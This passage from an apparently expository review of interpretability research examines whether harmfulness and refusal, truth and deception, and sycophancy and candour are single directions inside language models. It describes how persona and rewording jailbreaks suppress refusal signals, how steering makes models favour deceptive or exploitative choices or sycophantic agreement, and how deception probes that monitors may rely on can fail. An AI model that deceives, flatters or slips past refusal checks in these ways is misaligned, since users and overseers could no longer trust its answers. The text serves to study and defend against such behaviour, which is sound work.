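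They therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that sees harm should answer "Certainly", while one that is simply inclined to refuse should prefer "No". The examples in Zhao and colleagues' conference slides show the pattern:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness added | Harmfulness subtracted | Refusal added |
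|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | – | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | – | No | No |

The most informative entry is the last one for the bomb, where adding the refusal direction changed the model's answer from "Certainly" to "No", which would mean that making a bomb could not cause harm. If the direction represented harmfulness, adding it would have reinforced "Certainly". It evidently pushed the model toward a negative word regardless of the question.

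This raises doubts about the refusal direction too. In a discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader pointed out that answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the direction may mostly trigger words that models use to refuse, and may not represent a decision to decline. They expected that a model free to choose its own words would sometimes decline and sometimes give an answer amounting to "No". The experiment therefore shows that the harmfulness direction does something different from the refusal direction, but it doesn't show exactly what the refusal direction represents.

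A later study, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), reproduced the effect of harmfulness steering in only one of two models. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers about harm. In Llama-3.1-8B, it initially reversed 23%. But in a stricter test, which also steered with random directions and gave all the vectors the same length, the harm direction reversed no answers and pushed them toward "safe".

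Zhao and colleagues also found evidence for the separation without steering. Training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal harm signal, so they could build a harm detector on that signal. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, lowered the refusal signal but left the harm signal high.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of prompt in Llama-3.1-8B and found all four combinations of activity along the harmfulness and refusal directions. Plain harmful requests activated both directions, and harmless ones activated neither. Jailbreaks that assign the model a persona activated harmfulness but suppressed refusal. Jailbreaks that reword a request scored negative for harmfulness and positive for refusal. A single axis could not produce all four combinations. But the reworded requests had succeeded despite their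 positive refusal scores, so activity along the refusal direction does not guarantee a refusal.

### How far apart are the two directions?

Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence than the steering test because the directions came from different tokens, and a change of position can itself change a vector. Chua and colleagues used the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts for both directions and varied only the token, so calling one direction "refusal" relies on the evidence from the model's mistakes.

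The answer also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12, where Chua and colleagues describe them as tightly coupled, and was lowest between layers 20 and 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

In Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS-20B, the cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions depended heavily on which examples were contrasted to find them. One comparison gave 0.16. Another, at the end of the request, gave 0.977, because the examples for the two directions overlapped so much that a high value was almost inevitable. A third, within the model's written reasoning, where the examples overlapped less, gave 0.49.

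Low cosines near the end of the prompt also need careful interpretation. At the token just before the reply, activations in the four models that Reblitz-Richardson studied had thousands of entries but varied along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. In 15 dimensions, the cosines of random pairs have a standard deviation of about 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson reports a cosine of 0.10 between refusal and moral judgment in OLMo-3-7B and interprets it as active separation. But about a third of random pairs would be at least as close to a right angle, so we can't tell from this cosine whether the model separates the two or the low value is due to chance.

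Harm and refusal signals also peak at different layers, which is another reason to think they are separate. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model in which harm was easiest to detect at layer 9. The change in activations that accompanied refusal grew from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine with the harm direction never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. With harm detection in the middle layers and refusal in the late ones, the model could detect harm in several languages but refuse more reliably in some than in others.

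### Many directions can produce a refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. A text-only model should decline to phone a restaurant, and it can't translate a document that the user forgot to attach. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including these two. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between any two of the 11 directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals caused by missing information or abilities.

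Steering with any of these directions still had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. Stronger steering made it refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and this trade-off was similar for every direction. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing details or deflecting the question. This may be because the different kinds of refusal shared a core set of sparse autoencoder latents, with additional latents for particular styles.

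*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* searched for refusal directions without relying on averages. Its researchers, Wollschläger and colleagues, started from random vectors and optimized them to control refusal while leaving the answers to harmless requests unchanged when the direction was removed. They found whole regions of suitable directions, which they call concept cones. If *b*₁ to *b*_N are directions at right angles to one another, the cone contains every combination

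λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λ_N*b*_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

With two directions, the cone is a quarter of a plane, and any direction inside it promotes refusal. The weights on the directions can't be negative because subtracting one refusal direction from another could cancel their effects. All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions became less effective as dimensions were added. Larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than smaller ones.

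The researchers optimized every direction in the cones to produce the same target replies, so some directions may act on the same mechanism. The cones therefore do not prove that models have five separate reasons to refuse.

### When right angles are not enough

To find out whether two refusal directions were separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues removed one and measured the other. Let *v* and *r* be directions of length 1 at a right angle, and let *x* be an activation. Removing *v* from *x* does not immediately change the amount of *r*:

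*r* · (*x* − (*v* · *x*)*v*) = *r* · *x* − (*v* · *x*)(*r* · *v*) = *r* · *x*

But later parts of the network can connect the two directions. Suppose the next block adds one unit of *r* for each unit of *v* in its input. An activation with 2 units of *v* and 1 unit of *r* would then have 3 units of *r* after that block. If *v* had been removed first, the activation would still have only 1 unit of *r*. Such links would explain the earlier finding that removing one refusal direction changes another at a right angle to it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing either direction affected the other.

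They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if, at each of those layers,

- the cosine between the activation and λ is the same whether or not μ has been removed, and
- the cosine between the activation and μ is the same whether or not λ has been removed.

When they added this condition to the optimization, they still found several directions that affected refusal and barely influenced one another. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of these directions added up, as expected from separate mechanisms. Each new direction was less effective than the ones before it, so the model may have only a few such mechanisms, or the search may have become harder.

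The definition has a small flaw. A cosine depends on the length of the whole activation, so removing μ can change the cosine with λ even if the network never connects them. The error is minor if μ is only a small part of the activation.

Harmfulness and refusal would probably fail this test even though they are different features. The definition requires that neither influence the other, but adding harmfulness makes models refuse, so removing it should weaken the refusal signal. The influence seems to run mainly in that direction, since adding refusal did not make the model in Zhao and colleagues' test judge a cake recipe harmful.

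Reblitz-Richardson tested this influence more directly in OLMo-3 by copying parts of an activation between matched requests. Copying only the harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal. Copying 16 directions that carry broader moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on the model's moral judgments. Refusal in this model so seems to depend on a narrow harm signal, although most of what influences it lies outside the moral directions. The test used only 42 pairs of requests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced similar shares of both effects, 85% for refusal and 79% for moral judgment.

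### Training harmfulness and refusal to rise together

If a jailbreak works because the model recognizes harm but doesn't refuse, strengthening the link between the two should help. HARC, which stands for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a training method that aims to do this. Let *p*_harm be the cosine between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let *p*_ref be the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. The training penalties are

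- for a harmful request: max(0, *m* − *p*_harm) + max(0, *m* − *p*_ref)
- for a harmless request: max(0, *p*_harm) + max(0, *p*_ref)

where *m* is a target value. If *m* were 0.5, a jailbreak with *p*_harm = 0.6 and *p*_ref = 0.1 would have a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the weak refusal signal. HARC applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, because models often recognize harmful content while writing it even if they missed it in the request. Other parts of the training teach the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

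| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks, average of four methods | 43.0% → 9.2% | 63.2% → 13.3% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest benchmark) | 10.9% → 3.5% | 9.1% → 2.6% |
| Average score on general abilities | 0.668 → 0.670 | 0.714 → 0.717 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests also reduced jailbreaks to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen, but it raised wrongful refusals on XSTest to 23.9% and 33.9%. Some of HARC's advantage could come from its component that preserves harmless answers, which ordinary fine-tuning lacked.

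The need for such training is evidence against a single feature. If harmfulness and refusal were the same direction, no prompt could be high on one and low on the other, and there would be no gap for HARC to close. But adding the harmfulness direction already made ordinary chat models refuse, so HARC probably strengthened a link that earlier safety training had created.

OLMo-3's training history supports this account. Reblitz-Richardson tracked the model's moral directions through training and found that they had nearly reached their pretrained form before safety training began. The vector that separated harmful from harmless requests at that stage had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the later refusal direction. Both vectors had a split-half reliability of 0.99, so noise can't explain the low value. The model apparently learned to recognize moral content from ordinary text and acquired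 most of its refusal mechanism afterward.

It is less clear that HARC makes harmfulness cause refusal more strongly. Its penalties treat the harm and refusal scores separately, so training could raise the refusal score on harmful requests without making it depend on the harm score. The cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions rose in the trained layers, but this could reflect a new shared component. A better test would add the harmfulness direction to unfamiliar harmless requests, before and after training, and check whether training makes refusal follow more reliably.

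HARC also depends on a harm signal. Harmful requests disguised as code barely activated either direction, and HARC reduced their success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama. The main problem in those cases was that the model did not detect the harm.

### Which of these pairs are opposites?

Refusing and complying have opposite effects on a reply, except when a model answers only part of a request. Inside the model, compliance looks more like the absence of refusal than a separate feature. Harmless requests that models answer activate neither the harmfulness direction nor the refusal direction. Several directions can each produce a refusal.

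Harmful and harmless are contradictories when they describe requests, since any request that isn't harmful is harmless. A scale that measured only harm would therefore put harmless requests at zero, with nothing below them. In both Llama and Qwen, however, the reworded jailbreaks scored lower on harmfulness than ordinary harmless requests did. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewording made them resemble educational or safety-minded text, so the harm direction may have a negative end that represents something like reassurance. There may also be more than one harm direction, because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied between categories of risk, while refusal directions were more consistent.

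Harmful requests cause refusals, so the model's signals for harmfulness and refusal usually rise together. Subtracting the harmfulness signal may stop a refusal, but it does so by changing the model's judgment of the request.

A harmful reply and a refusal seem the most natural opposites, since they are the worst and the safest responses to a dangerous request. Chua and colleagues' measurements let us check this. Their harmfulness vector for replies is *H* − *B* and their refusal vector is *R* − *H*, where *B*, *H* and *R* are the average activations during ordinary helpful replies, harmful replies and refusals. If refusals were at the opposite end from harmful replies, moving from *H* to *R* would mean going back toward *B*, and the cosine between the two vectors would be close to −1. Even if the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine would be −0.5, because the vectors would be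 two sides of an equilateral triangle.

The cosine at layer 27 was instead +0.27 in Llama and +0.69 in Qwen. Sampling error in *H* can't explain these positive values, because *H* has opposite signs in the two vectors, so its error lowers the cosine. Refusals are therefore beyond harmful replies on the line that runs from ordinary help to harmful replies, not at the other end. This may be because refusals often mention the danger in their first sentence, while harmful replies may begin like any other helpful answer.

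## Is deception the negative of honesty?

For simple factual claims, language models seem to represent true and false as opposite ends of one direction, at least in their middle and late layers. But a true statement is not always an honest one, and no experiment has yet shown that deceptive behavior is the negative of honest behavior. The results fit better with the view that there are several kinds of deception, which partly share a signal.

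### Four pairs that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "honest" and "deceptive" for four different contrasts. A statement can be true or false. A speaker can intend to inform or to mislead. A reply can disclose a fact or conceal it. And a reply can be deceptive or simply not deceptive, which covers everything from a confession to small talk. Replies from the car dealer's chatbot show how these contrasts come apart:

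| Reply | Statement | Intent | The fault | Deceptive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The gearbox is failing." | true | honest | disclosed | no |
| "The gearbox is fine," based on a mistaken inspection report | false | honest | unknown to the chatbot | no |
| "It has had only one owner," to distract from the gearbox | true | dishonest | concealed | yes |
| "I can't discuss the inspection." | true | honest | concealed | no |
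| "It is in perfect condition." | false | dishonest | concealed | yes |
| "It is a blue estate with five doors." | true | neither | not mentioned | no |

The second reply is false but honest, and the third is true but misleading. The fourth openly withholds information, so it conceals the fault without deceiving anyone.

A direction for truth cannot also be a direction for honesty. Suppose a model labels a set of statements "True" or "False", and half of the statements are true. An honest model labels every statement correctly, and a deceptive one labels every statement incorrectly, so both answer "True" half the time. Subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one therefore cancels out both the truth of the statements and the choice of answer. Any remaining difference must come from something else, such as the instruction to lie.

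A probe that predicts a model's answer can also be mistaken for one that detects truth. Long and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model was about to answer "True" or "False". The probes worked under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions, and did best around layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts intact and reverses its answer late in processing. But the probes learned to predict the model's answer, which under deceptive instructions was mostly the opposite of the correct one, so their accuracy can't show whether the model still represented the truth separately.

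### The search for a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for representations of truth in LLaMA-2 models using short statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They first located the relevant activations by running a model on the claim that Toronto is in Canada and copying single activations from that run into a run on the claim that Chicago is in Canada. Activations at the end of the sentence, including those at the period, strongly affected whether the model called the Chicago claim true.

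At this position, true and false statements formed separate clusters in the larger models. Changing the activations along truth directions made the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. Mean-difference vectors affected the answers more than directions found with other probes.

The models were not just separating likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across negated statements about cities, the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability the model gave it was −0.63.

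These results are good evidence for a signed truth axis, but they don't cover neutral cases, and there is no obvious neutral example because a clear factual statement is either true or false. Marks and Tegmark also centered the activations for each dataset, which forces the averages for true and false statements to point in opposite directions. The interventions are more convincing because centering can't explain their effects, although a choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE" lets the output vary along only one axis.

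### Why truth probes fail on negated sentences

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements that contain "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced this failure to a second direction. In the form that Long and colleagues give, their model of an activation is

activation = *μ* + *τt*_G + *τpt*_P

where *μ* is the average for the dataset, *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction *t*_G works for both kinds of sentence, while the effect of *t*_P flips when the sentence contains "not".

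If the two directions are perpendicular, with lengths *g* and *q*, and *μ* is zero, a probe trained only on the two affirmative sentences below will point along (*g*, *q*). Its score for a sentence is *g* times the first coordinate plus *q* times the second, and a positive score means "true".

| Sentence | Coordinates | *g* = 1, *q* = 2 | *g* = 1, *q* = 1 | *g* = 2, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
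| Berlin is the capital of Germany. (true) | (*g*, *q*) | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Berlin is the capital of France. (false) | (−*g*, −*q*) | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Berlin is not the capital of France. (true) | (*g*, −*q*) | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Berlin is not the capital of Germany. (false) | (−*g*, *q*) | 3 | 0 | −3 |

The probe classifies the affirmative sentences correctly in every column. It misclassifies the negated ones when *q* is larger, is uninformative about them when the lengths are equal, and classifies them correctly when *g* is larger. The second coordinate is positive whenever Berlin appears with Germany, so it may represent a close association between the two instead of a kind of truth. Marks and Tegmark had proposed such an explanation.

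Training on all four sentences solves the problem because the true sentences then average (*g*, 0) and the false ones (−*g*, 0), which differ only along the general direction. A single direction is therefore enough to separate true statements from false ones, but finding it requires negated sentences as well as affirmative ones. According to a summary of *Truth is Universal*, a detector built on this idea identified lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. The detector classifies statements as true or false, so it should miss a lie made entirely of true statements, like the reply about the single owner.

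The truth directions for affirmative and negated sentences, (*g*, *q*) and (*g*, −*q*), have a cosine of (*g*² − *q*²)/(*g*² + *q*²), the earlier formula for two poles with a shared component. The cosines for the three columns are −0.6, 0 and 0.6. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression across the layers of LLaMA-2-13B, from opposed directions to perpendicular and then aligned ones.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this change across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. A probe trained on affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly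 from layer 4, but up to layer 10 it ranked almost all false negated statements above true ones. The model therefore seems to represent truth in two dimensions only during one stage of its processing.

### How well truth directions generalize

Truth probes depend on the task even in later layers. Poulis and colleagues compared probes trained on bare statements with probes trained on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Probes also transferred poorly to harder claims. One trained on claims about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims that required counting among five, although a probe trained on those harder claims reached 0.82.

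Other studies also report mixed results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions whether every model has a consistent truth direction, but reports that truthfulness probes generalize well. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transfer well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

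*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models have both general and specialized truth directions. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four but failed on lies told to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, so the failures did not mean that a general direction was missing.

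One of Ying and colleagues' datasets separates truth from honesty. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and they count true statements as lies because these violate the user's expectation. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. It should have scored near 0 if it had learned only truth, because the labels were reversed, and well above 0.5 if it had learned only a general signal for lying. The result suggests the probe learned some of the truth signal along with something specific to the dataset. The labels are debatable, though, since someone who says false things because the listener asked for them is not clearly being honest.

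Ordinary cosines between probes predicted poorly how well a probe would transfer, explaining 56% of the variation in performance between domains. A version that weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it explained 98%. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the scores that two probes give to the same texts, so it largely ignores differences along directions where the activations barely vary. Two truth probes at nearly right angles may therefore still score texts similarly.

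The general direction was less useful for steering than the specialized ones. Ying and colleagues measured how much higher the log probability of correct answers was than that of wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along specialized directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. When specialized directions helped, they made wrong answers less likely but did not make correct ones more likely. These effects are small, and the general direction came partly from lies told to please a user, so it may not suit a test of factual knowledge.

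### What ORBIT's angles measure

In *ORBIT*, a method for steering several traits at once, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) report a cosine of about −0.52 between their vectors for honesty and dishonesty, and 0.76 between those for deception and dishonesty. At first sight, these results suggest that honesty and dishonesty are only partly opposed.

How the vectors were built rules out that reading. Each vector is the difference between activations under prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. For deception, one prompt tells the model to mislead and the other tells it to be completely honest and transparent. If the honesty and dishonesty vectors follow this pattern, they measure the same contrast with opposite signs, and using the same prompts for both would guarantee a cosine of −1.

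Differences in wording are enough to explain the gap between −1 and −0.52, because they shrink the cosine just as sampling error does. The cosine would be −0.52 if about 52% of each vector's squared length came from the contrast they share and the rest from the wording of its own prompts. This explanation doesn't depend on where neutral text lies, so the result fits a signed axis and two separate features equally well. The 0.76 is a rough benchmark for how closely two vectors for nearly the same trait agree under this method. The cosine between honesty and dishonesty is smaller in magnitude, but we can't tell whether the traits or the prompts are responsible.

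Ghasemi and colleagues also recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The vectors may therefore represent instructions to be honest or deceptive rather than honest or deceptive replies. Comparing honest and deceptive prompts separately with neutral ones would be a better test.

### Exploitation without deception

If deception were part of a general axis from vice to virtue, making a model more exploitative should also make it more deceptive. In *Exploitation Without Deception*, Berg and Lulla (2026) tested this in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using psychology's Dark Triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They compared responses from a manipulative persona and a kind, honest one, and found three sparse autoencoder latents that distinguished them, labeled manipulation and control, disregard for societal expectations, and acting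 without consequences.

Strengthening all three raised the model's score on a 12-item test of antisocial choices from 1.38 to 2.15 on a five-point scale. Willingness to report a colleague's error for personal advantage rose from 2 to 4, as did willingness to claim credit for a team's work. The two items labeled deception, letting a colleague take the blame and concealing a car's defect from a buyer, stayed at 1, the lowest possible score.

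The two deception items can score above the bottom of the scale, so it is less likely that they stayed there because the test was too insensitive. When Berg and Lulla told the model in a prompt to be Machiavellian, the average score was 4.83, or 58 of 60 possible points, so neither item can have scored below 3. Strengthening a single latent also raised an item about ignoring bullying from 1 to 2, so steering can move an item off the bottom. The deception items' low scores are therefore some evidence that exploitation and deception can change separately.

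Berg and Lulla's second test of deception is much weaker. It was a game in which the model advised another player and could lie about the payoffs. The model gave the same answers under every kind of steering and even under the Machiavellian prompt. When they swapped the payoffs of the two options, the model still recommended the same option, so the game may have measured a default preference instead of honesty.

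Some forms of concealment did increase. The model became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding persist (from 2 to 3.6) and began to endorse hiding a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. If we count these as deception, the separation is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The findings are evidence against a single axis for all bad traits, but they do not show how deception relates to honesty, because none of the tests measured honesty separately.

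### Why deceptive answers are less stable

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as a raise they would miss by giving a teammate credit for an analysis. The models favored the honest option over the deceptive one about 80% of the time when they had to answer at once, and more often when they reasoned first.

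Rewording the dilemma, sampling a new chain of reasoning, and adding noise to the activations each flipped deceptive choices more often than honest ones. Yuan and colleagues propose that deception occupies narrower regions of the model's representation space, so a small disturbance is more likely to push the model out of them. Neither a signed axis with neutral text in the center nor two unrelated directions predicts this asymmetry.

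However, much of the asymmetry follows from honest answers being more common. Suppose a model answers 100 dilemmas twice, choosing honesty 80% of the time in each round. Because the two rounds are interchangeable, we should expect as many answers to change from honest to deceptive as from deceptive to honest. If eight answers change each way, 10% of the honest answers flip and 40% of the deceptive ones do. The deceptive answers would look less stable whatever the shape of the regions.

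A similar argument applies to noise. If dilemmas are normally distributed along a single axis with a standard deviation of 1, and the 80% above zero get honest answers, then the average honest answer is 1.19 from the boundary and the average deceptive answer is only 0.56 from it. The same amount of noise will therefore push a larger share of the deceptive answers across. So a signed axis predicts the asymmetry if the model's default is on the honest side.

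Yuan and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on how common honesty is. They took pairs of activations that led to the same kind of choice, moved gradually along a path from one to the other, and checked whether the model's probability for its original answer stayed above 50%. In Gemma 3 12B, it stayed above 50% on all 192 paths between honest choices but only 161 of 192 between deceptive ones. Qwen3-4B showed no difference without noise. With the most noise, the probability stayed above 50% on 172 honest paths and 164 deceptive ones, a difference small enough to be chance.

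The Gemma result suggests that deceptive choices are more scattered than honest ones, but the activations between them may not correspond to honest choices. Apart from rescaling, the last step from activation to token scores is linear, so a token that scores highest at two activations also scores highest everywhere on the straight line between them. If the interpolated activations went directly into this step, a drop in the deceptive option's probability below 50% would mean that other tokens gained probability, not that the model switched to the honest option. The activations for deceptive choices were also less similar to one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.94 for honest ones. This could mean that there are more ways to deceive than to be honest, or that the dilemmas that elicit deception are more varied.

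The experiment measures which action a model recommends from a set of options that people had labeled. Some options labeled deceptive, such as accepting praise and saying nothing, are forms of concealment. A model that recommends one of them is not itself deceiving the user, so it may not use the features that are active when a model lies.

### One honesty axis or several kinds of deception?

The best case for a signed honesty axis combines the evidence for truth directions with the assumption that models are honest by default. Changing activations along a truth direction can make a model accept false statements or reject true ones. Ying and colleagues' joint probe can use one direction to separate honest from dishonest text in very different settings, even though probes trained on one setting often fail in another. A default near the honest end of the axis would explain why neutral and truthful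 instructions produce similar activations, and why deceptive choices are easier to reverse.

However, a direction that separates honest from deceptive text exists under all four hypotheses, so finding one does not show that honesty and deception are opposites. The general direction also failed to make a model more truthful, while several specialized ones had some success. The signal that identified role-played deceivers was lower for feigned ignorance than for honest answers, and steering Qwen3-4B toward concealment features sometimes made it disclose the secret. These results are hard to explain if all deceptive replies fall at the negative end of a single honesty axis.

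The evidence supports a signed direction for the truth of simple statements, with true at one end and false at the other, in the middle and late layers of the models tested. For honest and deceptive behavior, it favors a partly shared signal along with features for particular kinds of deception. It does not show whether honesty has its own features or is what a model does when no deceptive feature is active. If honesty is only the absence of deceptive features, monitors that use deception probes may have no separate honesty signal to check.

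To test whether honesty has features of its own, researchers would need to compare disclosures and lies with neutral replies that are not honest answers by default, such as small talk and open refusals to answer. If it does, disclosures should differ from both kinds of neutral reply in a consistent way, and strengthening that difference should make a model volunteer facts it would otherwise leave out.

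## Is sycophancy the reverse of honest disagreement?

Sycophancy has no single opposite. A sycophantic reply can agree with a false claim, flatter the user or do both, and researchers have changed agreement and flattery separately inside several models. Subtracting a "sycophancy vector" doesn't reliably make a model candid. If the vector came from comparing agreement with disagreement, subtracting it also makes the model less likely to agree with true claims.

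### Candidates for the opposite

Suppose a user says that their new café will cover its costs within a month, although their own figures point to a year.

| Reply | Agrees? | Accurate? | Attitude to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brilliant plan! A month sounds right." | yes | no | flattering |
| "I see the appeal, but your figures point to a year." | no | yes | friendly |
| "Wrong. A year." | no | yes | cold |
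| "Only a fool would say a month. It will take a year." | no | yes | insulting |
| "It will never cover its costs." | no | no | neutral |
| "Brilliant plan! But your figures point to a year." | no | yes | flattering |

Candor, coldness, insult and plain disagreement each differ from sycophancy in a different way, so which one counts as its opposite depends on the comparison. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presented several perspectives. Two of its experiments added a challenging chatbot that questioned users' views. Without the neutral chatbot, the experiments could not have separated the effects of affirmation from those of challenge. The choice of opposite also matters for steering, because steering with emotion vectors can make a model less sycophantic but harsher, or the reverse.

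### The agreement grid

Factual claims let researchers separate agreement from accuracy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, sort replies into a grid:

| | The user says 18 − 12 = 6 | The user says 18 − 12 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **The model agrees** | genuine agreement ("6") | sycophantic agreement ("5") |
| **The model disagrees** | incorrect disagreement ("5") | correct disagreement ("6") |

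In sycophantic agreement, a model agrees with a user's false claim. Changing only the reply gives correct disagreement, which is what people usually mean by honest disagreement. Changing only the claim, so that it is true, gives genuine agreement. Changing both gives incorrect disagreement, the typical error of a contrarian.

Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could answer when asked neutrally, because a model that repeats a false claim out of ignorance is not being sycophantic. The right answer had to have a log probability at least 1 higher than the next best answer, making it at least about 2.7 times as likely, and the model had to give it in at least 80% of 50 samples.

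### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

One of their nine datasets had 8,000 arithmetic examples, and the other eight had about 4,000 examples each, on subjects such as cities, Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. They independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user. To make the praise clearly excessive, they had the user introduce themselves as a mathematics professor. Control replies used similar wording without flattery, such as "That's a passable question."

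For each behavior, Vennemeyer and colleagues computed the difference in mean end-of-reply activations between replies that showed it and all other replies. They then compared the main direction for each behavior across the datasets. In layers 2 to 10 of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99. This similarity fell to about 0.07 near layer 25 and rose moderately from layer 30. The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both kinds of agreement in every layer. GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and two Llama models showed the same pattern.

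Errors in classifying Llama-3.3-70B's activations also changed with depth. Classification from early-layer activations correctly identified 19,958 of 20,000 disagreements, but only 5,763 of 10,000 sycophantic agreements and 4,914 of 10,000 genuine ones, which is close to guessing between the two kinds of agreement. In late layers, it correctly identified more than 92% of each kind.

The two kinds of agreement can still have something in common at a cosine of 0.07. By the earlier formula for a shared component, the shared part is then about as long as the part that separates them, compared with about 14 times as long at a cosine of 0.99. Layer 25 could therefore still carry a sizable agreement signal, alongside a signal of about the same size for whether the claim is true.

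The researchers next added the vectors to three models while the models answered new questions. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered models agreed with nearly all the right claims and almost none of the wrong ones. The researchers therefore steered toward sycophantic agreement and praise, but away from genuine agreement. The table shows average changes across layers, in percentage points. A layer counts as selective if the target behavior changed by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other.

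| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another | Selective layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 54% |
| | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 31% |
| | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 | 25% |
| | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 | 17% |
| | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 | 41% |
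| | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 | 28% |
| | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 | 63% |

Steering in Qwen3-30B remained selective after they removed the other two behaviors' directions from the activations.

The effects were smaller on a harder test, which asked about common misconceptions such as a secret military base under Denver Airport. Without steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of replies. Subtracting the sycophantic-agreement vector lowered this to 45.3% and barely changed genuine agreement (6.2% to 6.0%). In conversations where users kept repeating a false belief, adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine-agreement vector. The two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

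These experiments separate praise from agreement, but they don't identify the opposite of praise. The classifier that measured praise gave negative remarks −1, neutral ones 0 and positive ones 1, and the researchers averaged the scores. A lower average could therefore mean less flattery or more insults. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues instead treat flattery as an excess:

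excess praise = max(0, praise given − praise warranted)

How much praise is warranted depends on how good the user's contribution is and how much one would expect from that person. Strong praise for solving an easy sum may suit a five-year-old but not an engineer. A cold reply with too little praise scores 0, the same as a reply with the right amount, so this scale has no negative values for coldness or insult.

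### Testing both sides of a question

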